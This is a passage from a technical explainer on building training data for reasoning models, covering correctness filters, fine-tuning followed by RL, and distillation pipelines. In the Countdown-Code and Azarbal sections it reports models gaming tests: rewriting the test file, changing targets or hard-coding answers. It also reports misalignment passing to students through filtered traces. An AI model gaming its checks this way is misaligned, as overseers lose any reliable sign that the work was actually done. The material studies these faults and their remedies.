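Yu and colleagues ran the wrong-answer test on more models. They sampled 16 traces from Qwen3-4B for each of 3,000 mathematics questions, which gave 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 wrong ones. They then fine-tuned students from the Qwen and Llama families on either the correct or the wrong traces. Students trained on wrong traces reached 97.7% of the mathematics accuracy, and 94.7% of the accuracy gain, of those trained on correct traces. On coding, science and general-knowledge benchmarks, the two groups' scores differed by about a point on average.

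Yu and colleagues conclude that such training mainly teaches ways of working, such as breaking a problem into parts and keeping a long derivation going. In one test, they fine-tuned the student on several hundred questions that it could already answer correctly at least seven times out of eight. This worked about as well as fine-tuning on 3,000 random questions, so the student can't have gained much from learning new answers. In another test, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1% of the training questions before fine-tuning and 34.6% after training on wrong traces only, so it had not simply memorised the wrong answers.

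The SFT loss also helps to explain this. The correct and wrong traces in these experiments averaged about 1,300 tokens. If a wrong trace contains one mistaken step of 20 tokens, that step is about 1.5% of the text the student learns to reproduce. Later steps may use the wrong number, but the reasoning from it can still be sound.

Filtering also has the drawback of removing hard questions. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on about 1,000 traces with training on only the 421 correct ones. The model trained on the full set scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 43.3% for the model trained on correct traces, and 53.3% compared with 33.3% on another competition. The filter had mostly removed long traces on difficult problems. But the full set was also more than twice as large, so its advantage may be partly due to size.

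A similar problem affects Yu and colleagues' main comparison. Models produce more wrong traces on hard questions, so the set of wrong traces probably contained harder questions than the set of correct ones. Training on harder questions may have offset some of the harm from the errors. Comparing equal numbers of correct and wrong traces for the same questions would separate the effect of correctness from the effect of difficulty.

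When correct traces are scarce, adding wrong ones can help. With 512 correct traces, adding five wrong traces for each correct one raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's score from 20.4% to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew.

### When wrong traces do harm

Small students may be more vulnerable to errors in their training data. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on GSM8K's worked solutions. They inserted realistic mistakes, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and usually carried each mistake through to the final answer. Accuracy with two attempts per question fell from 43.6% with clean data to an average of 13.8% when every example was corrupted.

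The experiments of Li and Yu differ in more than the size of the student. They edited short human solutions, so nearly every example contained an error within a few lines of text. The most harmful combination was a correct trace followed by a wrong final answer, because it teaches the student to ignore its own reasoning when it gives the final answer, which is the only part the benchmark scores.

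Systematic errors are also more harmful than random ones. Random errors are spread over many wrong continuations, so the correct one stays the most common, as the digit calculation shows. If a teacher makes the same mistake every time, that mistake becomes the most likely continuation.

It also matters which model wrote the traces. In the OpenThoughts, Li and Yu experiments, another model wrote them, so the student could learn even from unsuccessful traces. In a self-training loop like STaR, the model trains on its own traces. Without filtering, the SFT gradients on these traces would average to zero at the first update, so all of the training signal in that update comes from filtering.

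DeepSeek's pipeline falls between these cases. V3-Base could learn a great deal from Dev2's traces whether or not they were correct, but the filter may be why Dev3 scored higher than Dev2 on AIME.

Benchmark scores also miss some kinds of harm, because most of these benchmarks grade only the final answer. A student could assert false intermediate steps more often without losing points. *EntroCoT* (2026) reports that dealing with wrong steps in traces with correct answers raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy by 2.71%, so errors in the working can matter even when the answer is right. The students had also seen a lot of mathematics before fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over to medicine or law, where a fluent trace could teach a false fact that the student cannot correct.

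### Fine-tuning scores and later RL

Guha and colleagues chose each option by how well the student scored right after fine-tuning, and did not study data for RL. In a pipeline like DeepSeek's, where more RL follows, the data that give the best score after fine-tuning may not give the best final model.

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters to compare scores before and after RL. In one set of runs with Llama3-8B, the fine-tuning score explained only 43% of the variation in the final score. Eight passes through the same examples gave a higher fine-tuning score than two, but a worse result after RL. The fine-tuning score was similarly misleading when models trained on only the shortest traces. After RL, some fine-tuned Qwen3 models scored lower than the same model trained with RL alone.

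One possible reason is that GRPO needs groups with both right and wrong answers. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both score 50%, but only the second produces such groups. Consistent with this, Kang and colleagues found that the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts predicted the final result better than the ordinary score did. The loss on held-out reasoning examples was also a better predictor.

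Other experiments also suggest that a high score after fine-tuning can be a poor guide to results after RL. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), which trained agents to navigate between screens, RL reached the highest reward when it started after one pass of fine-tuning rather than after more passes, up to five. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that stronger fine-tuned models could end up well below weaker ones after identical RL. It attributes this to a mismatch between the fine-tuning examples, which often come from another model, and the student's own samples, which RL uses. Reweighting the fine-tuning loss to correct for this mismatch raised the share of AIME 2025 problems solved within eight attempts by up to 30 points.

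Misra and colleagues also ran GRPO on each of their 361 fine-tuned models. The model fine-tuned on clean data reached 60.7%, and the worst model fine-tuned on corrupted data finished only 1.8 points lower. RL without fine-tuning reached 35.0%. Scores before GRPO were almost uncorrelated with final scores, though the final scores were so close together that there was little variation to predict.

The best starting data in this experiment contained almost no reasoning. RL reached 69.3% after fine-tuning on eight three-line examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, but only 60.9% after fine-tuning on eight examples with correct sums. False arithmetic is unlikely to be better in itself, so the gap suggests that results varied considerably from run to run. The scoring program also required answers in an exact format, which even eight examples can teach.

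For this small model on grade-school problems, RL repaired nearly all the damage from wrong traces. RL can do this only if the model still finds some correct solutions and a reliable checker rewards them. On harder problems, variety in the starting data may matter more than correctness, and filtering can reduce that variety. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) argues that, even for a fixed set of problems, the variety of solutions used in fine-tuning shapes what a model explores during RL. If so, that is another reason to keep several different answers per question, even where they add little to the fine-tuning score.

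## Faults that survive a correctness filter

A better checker would have caught most of the wrong traces in the OpenThoughts experiments and related studies. Other faults pass even a filter that works as designed, because they don't change the outcome it checks.

Let $f$ be any feature of a trace, such as a false step or a habit of thinking about the tests. Bayes' rule gives its share among the accepted traces:

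$$P(f \mid \text{pass}) = P(f)\,\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid f)}{P(\text{pass})}.$$

A correctness filter makes features that tend to produce wrong answers rarer and features that help a trace pass more common. Features that have no effect on the answer stay as common as before. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of every token in the accepted traces, so the student learns any features that remain along with the answers.

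### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Many false steps lead to a wrong answer, and a correctness filter removes the traces that contain them. Misra and colleagues sorted 601 wrong-answer traces from a small model and found that early errors typically carried through to the end. The errors that survive the filter either cancel out or occur in steps the answer doesn't depend on.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) classified such errors in solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model they had trained with RL on final answers alone. One type is numerical coincidence, as in their example of a solution that cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4, which happens to be right. Another is the "miracle step", where the correct result appears without a derivation after steps that don't lead to it.

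To investigate miracle steps, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and collected its top 64 candidate answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other faults. The model may therefore have memorised some answers during pretraining, although they note that the evidence is only correlational.

Several audits have counted faults in solutions with correct answers. *ProcessBench* (2024) covers four sets of mathematics problems of increasing difficulty. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues (not the DeepSeek team) had mathematics graduate students read solutions to competition problems by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues examined physics solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

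| Audit | Problems | Correct-answer solutions with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| *ProcessBench* | Grade-school mathematics | 3.5% |
| *ProcessBench* | Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 51.8% |
| *Right Is Not Enough* | Competition mathematics | 50.4% (59 of 117) |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Hard physics | 15.6% (24 of 154) |

Newer models may partly explain the lower figure in physics, but the standards also differ. The graduate students rejected any solution with a logical gap or an unjustified conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues counted only false claims and accepted plausible but unproved steps. None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems met the stricter standard. *Right Is Not Enough* also states in its introduction that 57.7% of sampled traces from a public fine-tuning dataset were flawed, but its table gives 57.7% as the share that were sound.

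Many of these faults are minor. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models found an average of 0.99 defects per correct-answer trace on AIME 2026 problems, 0.17 of them fatal to the argument. Wrong-answer traces averaged 4.86 defects, 2.31 of them fatal. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that models mostly don't use their erroneous steps to derive the final answer. Many audits count an abandoned false start as an error, but it does less harm to the argument than a miracle step.

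Counting faults doesn't show that a student model inherits them. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems. The generator records which quantities each problem needs, so a program can check every step of a trace. The team trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch and varied only the traces, keeping the answers correct so that every training set would pass an answer check.

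| Training traces | Accuracy on problems of familiar length | Accuracy on the longest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 58.0% |
| Lightly shuffled (10%) | 99.9% | 60.1% |
| Taken from a different problem | 81.7% | 17.4% |

Neither group of students trained on damaged traces ever wrote a valid trace. When the shuffling was light, accuracy did not reveal this. The students trained on swapped traces did well on short problems but failed on long ones, where always answering zero would score about 15%. Even the control model, trained on valid traces, wrote invalid traces for 31.6% of its correct answers on the longest problems. The experiment used damage far cruder than any in real harvested data, but it shows that a student can learn to give right answers with invalid reasoning.

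### Countdown-Code: hacks that pass the tests

With code, a trace can pass the check without solving the problem. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task based on the Countdown numbers game, in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model receives a solution file and a test file, and returns edited versions of both. It can solve the puzzle, rewrite the test to accept anything, or change the target to a number it can reach. A separate program, hidden from the model, checks the answer against the original puzzle.

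Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 traces from a teacher model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. They kept the 15,599 traces that passed the tests. About 190 of these (1.2%) were hacks.

Every hack passes the filter by definition, so filtering could only increase the share of hacks. The increase was small here because nearly all the traces passed, but it would be much larger on harder problems. If a teacher solves a problem legitimately in 10% of its samples and hacks it in another 2%, hacks rise from 2% of the samples to a sixth of what the filter keeps.

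As a control, the team first ran GRPO on eight small open models without fine-tuning, using the tests as the reward. Two models learned to hack the reward. The team then fine-tuned the other six on the filtered traces and ran the same RL. The fine-tuned models began with hacking rates near zero, but the rate climbed to 80–90% during training in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3% of problems. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

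A second control showed that the hacks in the fine-tuning data caused the hacking during RL. When the team removed them and repeated the RL on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles without hacking.

The GRPO advantage explains how so few examples can matter. Each training step used a batch of 32, with eight responses per problem. If that means 32 problems, and the student cheats at the rate found in its training data, each step contains about three hacks. On a problem the student can't solve, a single hack is the only response in its group to earn a reward, so its advantage is 2.47. If the student never cheats, RL has no hacks to reinforce. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found that the same kind of seeding helps determine which flaw in a model judge RL exploits first.

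The share of hacks in the data seems to matter more than their number. Further tests used sets of 2,000 traces in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate had stayed below 20% after training on the original set, which had about 190 hacks, but it reached about 80% after training on the smaller set with 100 hacks. The two Qwen models in this test levelled off at about 19% and 40% when hacks made up 5% of the data, and at 45% to 52% when they made up 10% or 20%.

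The students also seem to have inherited the teacher's method of cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through RL alone, changed the target instead. The two models differ in size, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The habit spread to other tasks, such as HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share with hard-coded answers rose from 4% before training to 41% after RL for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A language model made these judgements, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.

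### Honest answers from a prompt that encouraged cheating

The filter in Countdown-Code let some hacks through. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) used a filter that let none through, and hacking still increased.

Each coding problem in the experiment came with several test cases, one of which was wrong, so only a program with a special case for that input could pass them all.

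1. They told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if this required special-casing. It did so in 28% of its responses.
2. They sampled ten responses to each problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining hacks. A model judge did most of the work, and the researchers caught two or three more hacks by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. They deleted the instruction to pass the tests from the prompts.
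4. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the result.

The trained model special-cased new problems of the same kind significantly more often than the original model did. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned another copy on honest responses without changing the prompt between sampling and training, and that copy hacked less.

The traces suggest why. Half of them mentioned the test cases, 32% included a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified a test as wrong. One trace was for a task to find the smallest of three numbers, where a test expected 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0. It includes the idea of adding a condition to get around the wrong test, followed by a decision to write the correct logic first, and ends with a one-line program without the condition. The filter checks only the program, but fine-tuning also trains the model on the reasoning before it.

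Training therefore makes thoughts of special-casing more common but also teaches the model to reject the idea. Suppose a model has such thoughts in 10% of its traces and acts on half of them, for a hacking rate of 5%. If training makes the thoughts appear in 32% of traces and the model then acts on 30% of them, the hacking rate nearly doubles, to 9.6%. If a model began with such thoughts in 80% of its traces, also acted on half of them, and ended at the same 32% and 30%, its hacking rate would fall from 40% to 9.6%.

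The results on other models are consistent with this. Training on GPT-4o-mini's honest traces increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before training. In every model, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than ordinary training did.

Azarbal and colleagues also report that their method produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on nothing but hacks. A commenter objected that the ordinary training had kept the instruction to pass the tests, which teaches a model to cheat when told to. That makes the comparison less striking. The researchers haven't tested training on the answers without the reasoning, which would show more directly whether the deliberation is responsible. They think this effect is almost certainly not why current frontier models hack.

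Reasoning data is often generated with one prompt and used for training with another. STaR, for example, generated some of its rationales by giving the model the correct answer as a hint, then deleted the hint before training. The student could therefore learn to reason backwards from an answer it hadn't been given.

### Subliminal learning

A reader can at least see the mentions of tests in those traces, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pass on a trait through text with no visible sign of it.

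*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A system prompt tells the teacher model that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter removes everything except numbers and separators. The student starts from the same model without the prompt and trains on the sequences. Afterwards, it says "cat" more often when asked for its favourite animal.

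Cloud and colleagues also ran a version with reasoning traces. The teacher was a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, and it solved GSM8K problems step by step. The researchers removed traces with wrong answers and traces that showed signs of misalignment. Students trained on the rest still gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of ordinary teachers gave few or none.

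The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let the student have parameters $\theta_0$ and the teacher $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the small change that gave it the trait. On any input, their outputs differ by approximately $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The component of this movement in the teacher's direction is proportional to

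$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

So imitating the teacher on any input, including number sequences, moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it no further away. If the student starts from a different point than the teacher did, their outputs no longer differ by $J\Delta$ and the argument fails. The argument also covers only a small training step on the teacher's full outputs, whereas a harvest contains filtered samples of text.

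Even a weak effect at each training step can add up. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) studied small student networks that learned to classify handwritten digits by matching a teacher's outputs that were unrelated to the task. The training gradient was almost perpendicular to the one that would improve classification, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the cosine was positive on 78% of steps. The students averaged 55% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

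When developers sample training data from their own checkpoint, the model that generates the data and the model trained on it usually meet the condition of sharing a base. Dev2 and Dev3 both descended from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so Dev2's mathematics traces could in principle have passed on tendencies it had learned from RL in other areas. DeepSeek's small Qwen and Llama models started from different bases and should have been much less likely to pick up such tendencies. DeepSeek reports no test of either case.

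Nief and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the effect is strong in practice. They found it only with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and it disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters. It also depended on the prompt. In one setup, training raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, but only to 12.9% when they left out the system prompt used in training. The risk may therefore be small for a developer who updates every parameter. However, Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

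Kim and Choi (2026) report in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that traits can also pass to a student during RL, through a judge's scores.

### Auditing the reasoning

The most direct remedy for bad reasoning is to check the reasoning itself. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a list of criteria for each problem and score sample solutions against it, then trained a small model to predict the scores. That model's score replaced the final-answer check as the reward in RL. The share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the team attributes to more detailed solutions. Gemini also judged which solutions were sound, so the RL-trained model could have learned to satisfy Gemini, though human checks found no sign of this bias.

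The scoring model would be an imperfect filter for collecting solutions. In a test on solutions with correct answers, 17.6% of those it gave the top score still had faulty reasoning.

Giving an auditor the correct answer doesn't seem to help it find faulty reasoning that reaches that answer. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to find errors in their physics traces. Providing the correct answer raised the share of wrong-answer traces the models caught by 30 percentage points. For faulty traces with correct answers, the share caught was 8 points lower, a difference within the margin of error. When the researchers told seven of these models that a trace's wrong answer was correct, the rate at which they flagged an error fell by 66 points. An auditor that performs well on a mixture of right and wrong answers may therefore do much worse on a filtered set, where every answer is right.

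*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a theorem prover to check reasoning steps instead of relying on a model's opinion of them. A model translated each step into formal logic, the prover checked whether it followed, and the model tried again if it failed. On one set of legal reasoning problems, this cut Llama-3.1-8B's share of unverified steps from 39% to 10%. The team also built about 6,000 fine-tuning examples that contain a failed step, a marker for backtracking and a verified correction. The method suits puzzles with stated premises better than open mathematics, and a wrong translation can make a bad step look valid. The training loss also covers the failed steps, so a student model learns to produce them as well as correct them.

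### Cleaning the data and changing the prompts

Khalifa and colleagues compared four remedies for hacking in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All four cut the hacking rate to below 20%, but the model solved the puzzles better with some remedies than with others.

| Remedy | Honest performance |
|---|---|
| Remove hacks before fine-tuning | About 78%, the highest |
| Reduce the reward for hacks during RL | Recovered and kept improving |
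| Forbid tampering in the prompt | About 40% with mild wording, zero with strict wording |
| Permit hacking in the training prompt, then remove the permission | Fell early, then partly recovered |

Removing the hacks beforehand requires one reliable check of every trace, while reducing the reward requires a detector throughout RL. Both were easy in Countdown-Code because every hack changes a file or the puzzle's numbers, which a simple comparison reveals. A program that hard-codes its answers is harder to detect. Reducing the reward also helped outside the original task, lowering the hacking rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%.

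When some hacks are bound to remain in the demonstrations, a developer can add a second source of reward. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) tested this on the Countdown-Code task with hacks in 10% of the demonstrations, combining the test result with a learned reward for resembling the demonstrations. The model hacked very little and solved nearly as many puzzles as one trained on the true reward. This worked because most of the demonstrations were honest, and according to the paper, the method won't always prevent hacking.

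Inoculation prompting, the last remedy in the table, gives the model a reason for the bad behaviour during training and removes that reason in use. During RL the prompt told the model about the loophole, and it hacked nearly every time. Without that sentence in the prompt, hacking almost disappeared. Azarbal and colleagues propose a related method that reverses their experiment by sampling responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and training on them under a more permissive one. Both methods require the developer to know which behaviour to mention, so they can't help with a fault that nobody has noticed.

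Subliminal traits are harder to filter because the text may contain no sign of them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that students copy their teachers' individual internal activations rather than the broader meaning of the trait. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effect disappeared when the loss excluded tokens where the teacher's and student's predictions differed. But in a harvest, those are also the tokens where the RL checkpoint has learned something the base model hasn't, so excluding them could remove much of what the fine-tuning is meant to teach.

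## From Qwen3 to DeepSeek-V4: how later pipelines changed the recipe

Later developers mostly kept R1's cold start and its RL on checkable problems. They changed the next stage, which turns a model that reasons well about mathematics and code into a general assistant. For R1, DeepSeek had fine-tuned a fresh copy of its base model on traces from an RL checkpoint. Alibaba's Qwen team also collected such traces but fine-tuned the RL checkpoint itself. DeepSeek later trained a separate specialist model for each domain, then trained a single student model to learn from all of them on text the student generated.

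### Qwen3's four stages

The Qwen team released Qwen3 in spring 2025. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four training stages. According to Lambert, only the 32-billion- and 235-billion-parameter models went through them.

1. Cold start: fine-tune the base model on a small set of long traces from QwQ-32B, the team's earlier reasoning model.
2. Reasoning RL: run GRPO on 3,995 problems with checkable answers.
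3. Thinking mode fusion: fine-tune the model from stage 2 on a mixture of reasoning traces and direct answers.
4. General RL: train on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions and using tools.

For the cold start, the team first used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an older model, to filter out questions whose answers would be hard to check and questions the model could answer correctly without written reasoning. The team then sampled several QwQ-32B traces for each remaining question. It discarded traces that had wrong answers, repeated themselves heavily, mixed languages, contradicted their reasoning in the summary, or were clearly guesses. An answer check would miss the last two faults.

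The team used only part of the remaining data, and recommends using as few examples and training steps as possible at this stage so that RL has room to improve the model. This agrees with experiments by Kang and colleagues, in which more passes through the fine-tuning data raised the score before RL but lowered the score after it.

For stage 2, the team chose the hardest problems that were new to the model but still learnable. The largest model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps.

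In stage 3, the team used rejection sampling, drawing traces from the stage 2 model on the stage 1 questions and keeping the ones that passed the team's checks. It mixed these traces with direct answers to coding, writing, translation and other requests, and added a prompt flag that turns reasoning on or off.

In R1's pipeline, Dev3 had to learn its reasoning from the collected traces. Qwen3 could already reason, so its team included traces to keep the extra fine-tuning from damaging that ability. This should work because SFT on a model's own unfiltered samples hardly changes it at first. Once training on direct answers starts to shift the model away from its old behavior, training on the traces counteracts that shift. The finished model's score of 85.7% on AIME 2024 is at least consistent with this.

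Stage 4 of Qwen3's training uses all three kinds of checker: rules, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scoring responses against a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences for questions that have no reference answer.

The Qwen team skipped the four stages for its six smaller models. It fine-tuned them on the large models' outputs, then used on-policy distillation, in which each small model writes its own responses and learns to match a large model's next-token probabilities. The team reports that this took a tenth of the GPU hours of the four-stage pipeline and gave better results, both with one attempt per problem and with 64. The saving depends on already having the large models. For its later vision models, described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the team put distillation between fine-tuning and RL. The distillation data contained only text, but reasoning about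 images improved too.

### Olmo 3: a pipeline that outsiders can rerun

Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba published enough data for others to repeat these steps. The Allen Institute for AI, by contrast, released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints from every stage of *Olmo 3* (2025). The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model came close to Qwen3-32B on reasoning benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens.

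The release allows experiments that R1's doesn't. A researcher can trace a habit in the model's reasoning back to the training examples that contain it, or remove one kind of trace from the fine-tuning data and repeat that stage from the checkpoint just before it. A variant called RL-Zero shows how the base model's training data affects RL. Researchers can't use Qwen3-32B for this work because Alibaba didn't release its base model.

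For example, *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses the checkpoints. For the 7-billion-parameter chat version, it lists the base model, the model after SFT, the model after direct preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse responses) and the final model. The sequence has one SFT stage and, unlike R1's, never returns to the base model.

### Specialists first, then one model

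DeepSeek spent far more on RL after R1. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the RL budget exceeded 10% of the cost of pretraining. R1's entire training, including data creation, had cost about 5% as much as training its base model.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline that largely follows V3.2's. DeepSeek trains a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, instruction following or tool use. Each specialist starts from the base model and goes through SFT on data from its domain, then GRPO with rewards designed for that domain. On tasks that rules can't check, the model in training also acts as the judge. V4's pipeline entirely replaces V3.2's mixed RL stage, which trained one model on several kinds of task at once, with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists.

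Separate training avoids conflicts between rewards. For example, DeepSeek trained different specialists for V4's three levels of reasoning effort, using different length penalties. A single RL run would have had to reward short and long reasoning at the same time.

Other developers have adopted the pattern. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling twelve specialists into one model. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes first merging several fine-tuned models into a student, then distilling the RL specialists into it.

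By September 2026, DeepSeek was calling SFT followed by RL and on-policy distillation the standard approach. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) introduces no new training algorithm and credits essentially all of the gains to better tasks. Models now build many of these tasks, each with a problem, an environment and a way to check the result. For coding, several agents attempt a new task, and another inspects their work for errors in the task and ways to cheat. If it finds any, a repair agent fixes the task and sends it back for another inspection. This moves some of the quality control from the traces to the checker, so that its flaws can be fixed before a model learns to exploit them during RL.

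### How on-policy distillation works

The student writes a response to a prompt. A teacher then reads that response and, at every position, gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. DeepSeek writes the loss for $N$ specialists $\pi_{E_1},\dots,\pi_{E_N}$ as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big),$$

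where $w_i$ is the weight of specialist $i$. For one prompt $x$ and one teacher $\pi_E$, the divergence breaks up into a sum over positions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_E)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t}\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_E(v\mid x,y_{<t})}\right].$$

The inner sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $y_{<t}$ is the student's output so far. This is the reverse KL divergence, because the average is over the student's text. Fine-tuning on a teacher's traces minimises the forward KL divergence, which averages over the teacher's text.

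Take the sum of the primes below 20 again, and suppose the student begins its list with 1 in 60% of its responses and with 2 in the rest. The teacher gives these openings probabilities of 1% and 99%. The divergence at that position is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.01}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.99}\approx 2.09.$$

The correction is zero where the student and teacher models agree, so it falls on the token where the student goes wrong. GRPO would instead give every token in the response the same advantage.

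A method that takes less computation uses only the token the student wrote and sets its advantage to $\log(\pi_E/\pi_\theta)$. In the example, this is −4.09 when the student writes 1 and +0.91 when it writes 2. The average is −2.09, the negative of the divergence, but single samples are far from it. DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable, so it compares the full distributions. With a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens and more than ten teachers, storing all the probabilities would take too much space, so DeepSeek stores the output of each teacher's last layer and recomputes the probabilities when it needs them.

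| | Fine-tuning on a harvest | GRPO | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer of the text | Usually another model or an earlier checkpoint | The student | The student |
| Training signal | One target token at each position | One advantage for the whole response | Teacher's probability for every token at each position |
| The student's own mistakes | Absent from the data | Make the whole response less likely | Corrected where they occur |
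| Check for correctness | Once, before training | On every response | None at this stage |

The third row matters most for long traces, where a fine-tuned model's early errors can compound. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text, so the text includes its errors. If the student counts 1 as a prime, the teacher may give a higher probability to a token that begins a correction, and the student can learn to recover. But the teacher's predictions might be poor after an opening it would never have written.

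The last row is a drawback. A harvest is filtered before the student trains on it, but distillation has no comparable filter, so a student that matched its teacher perfectly would also copy the teacher's errors. If a specialist had learned to exploit a flaw in its grader during RL, the student would learn that too. Distillation also fits the conditions for subliminal learning better than a harvest does, at least when the student and the specialists share a base model, because the student trains on the teacher's full probabilities instead of on filtered text.

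Even without a filter, sampling can bias the training data toward short responses. DeepSeek's computing cluster may interrupt a response at any time, and restarting interrupted responses from scratch would favour short ones, which are more likely to finish. If half of a model's responses were long, and half of those were interrupted and redrawn until one finished, long responses would make up only a third of the training data. DeepSeek avoids this by saving each response token by token and resuming where it stopped.

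### What the student loses outside its training data

DeepSeek says that on-policy distillation avoids the performance loss common when developers average specialists' weights or use mixed RL. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well the specialists' abilities carry over.

Their student was Qwen3-8B, a finished reasoning model. They used RL to train copies of it as specialists on three sets of mathematics problems, then distilled the specialists into the original. A separate test used the larger Qwen3-32B as the teacher. Across these experiments, the students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on GSM8K and MATH-500, which resemble the training problems. On harder competition problems (AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 and 2025), the students scored 2% to 16% lower than the original Qwen3-8B.

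| Training | Average loss on the harder competitions |
|---|---|
| RL on one problem set | 11.4 points |
| Distillation from one of those specialists | 8.6 points |
| Mixed RL on two or three problem sets | 15.7 points |
| Distillation from two or three specialists | 11.2 points |
| Distillation from Qwen3-32B | 3.0 points |

Distillation caused less forgetting than RL, by 25% with one problem set and by 29% with several. Its weight updates were also about half as large on average. The smaller updates may explain the reduced forgetting, but Wang and colleagues haven't shown that they cause it.

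The specialists had become worse at competition problems, so their students could have inherited the loss. But the student taught by Qwen3-32B also got worse, even though Qwen3-32B is better than the student at these problems. The training data seem to be the main cause. When Wang and colleagues kept Qwen3-32B as the teacher but replaced a tenth of the GSM8K questions with a broader set, the student beat the original on all five benchmarks. They measured AIME differently in this test, counting a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, so the recovery may look more complete than it is.

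Skills also combined poorly. One student learned coding from one teacher and how to work with long documents from another, and improved at both. On questions about long pieces of code, it stayed at 44%, while its teachers scored 50% and 58%. Mixed RL reached 46% on these questions but scored lower on long documents in general.

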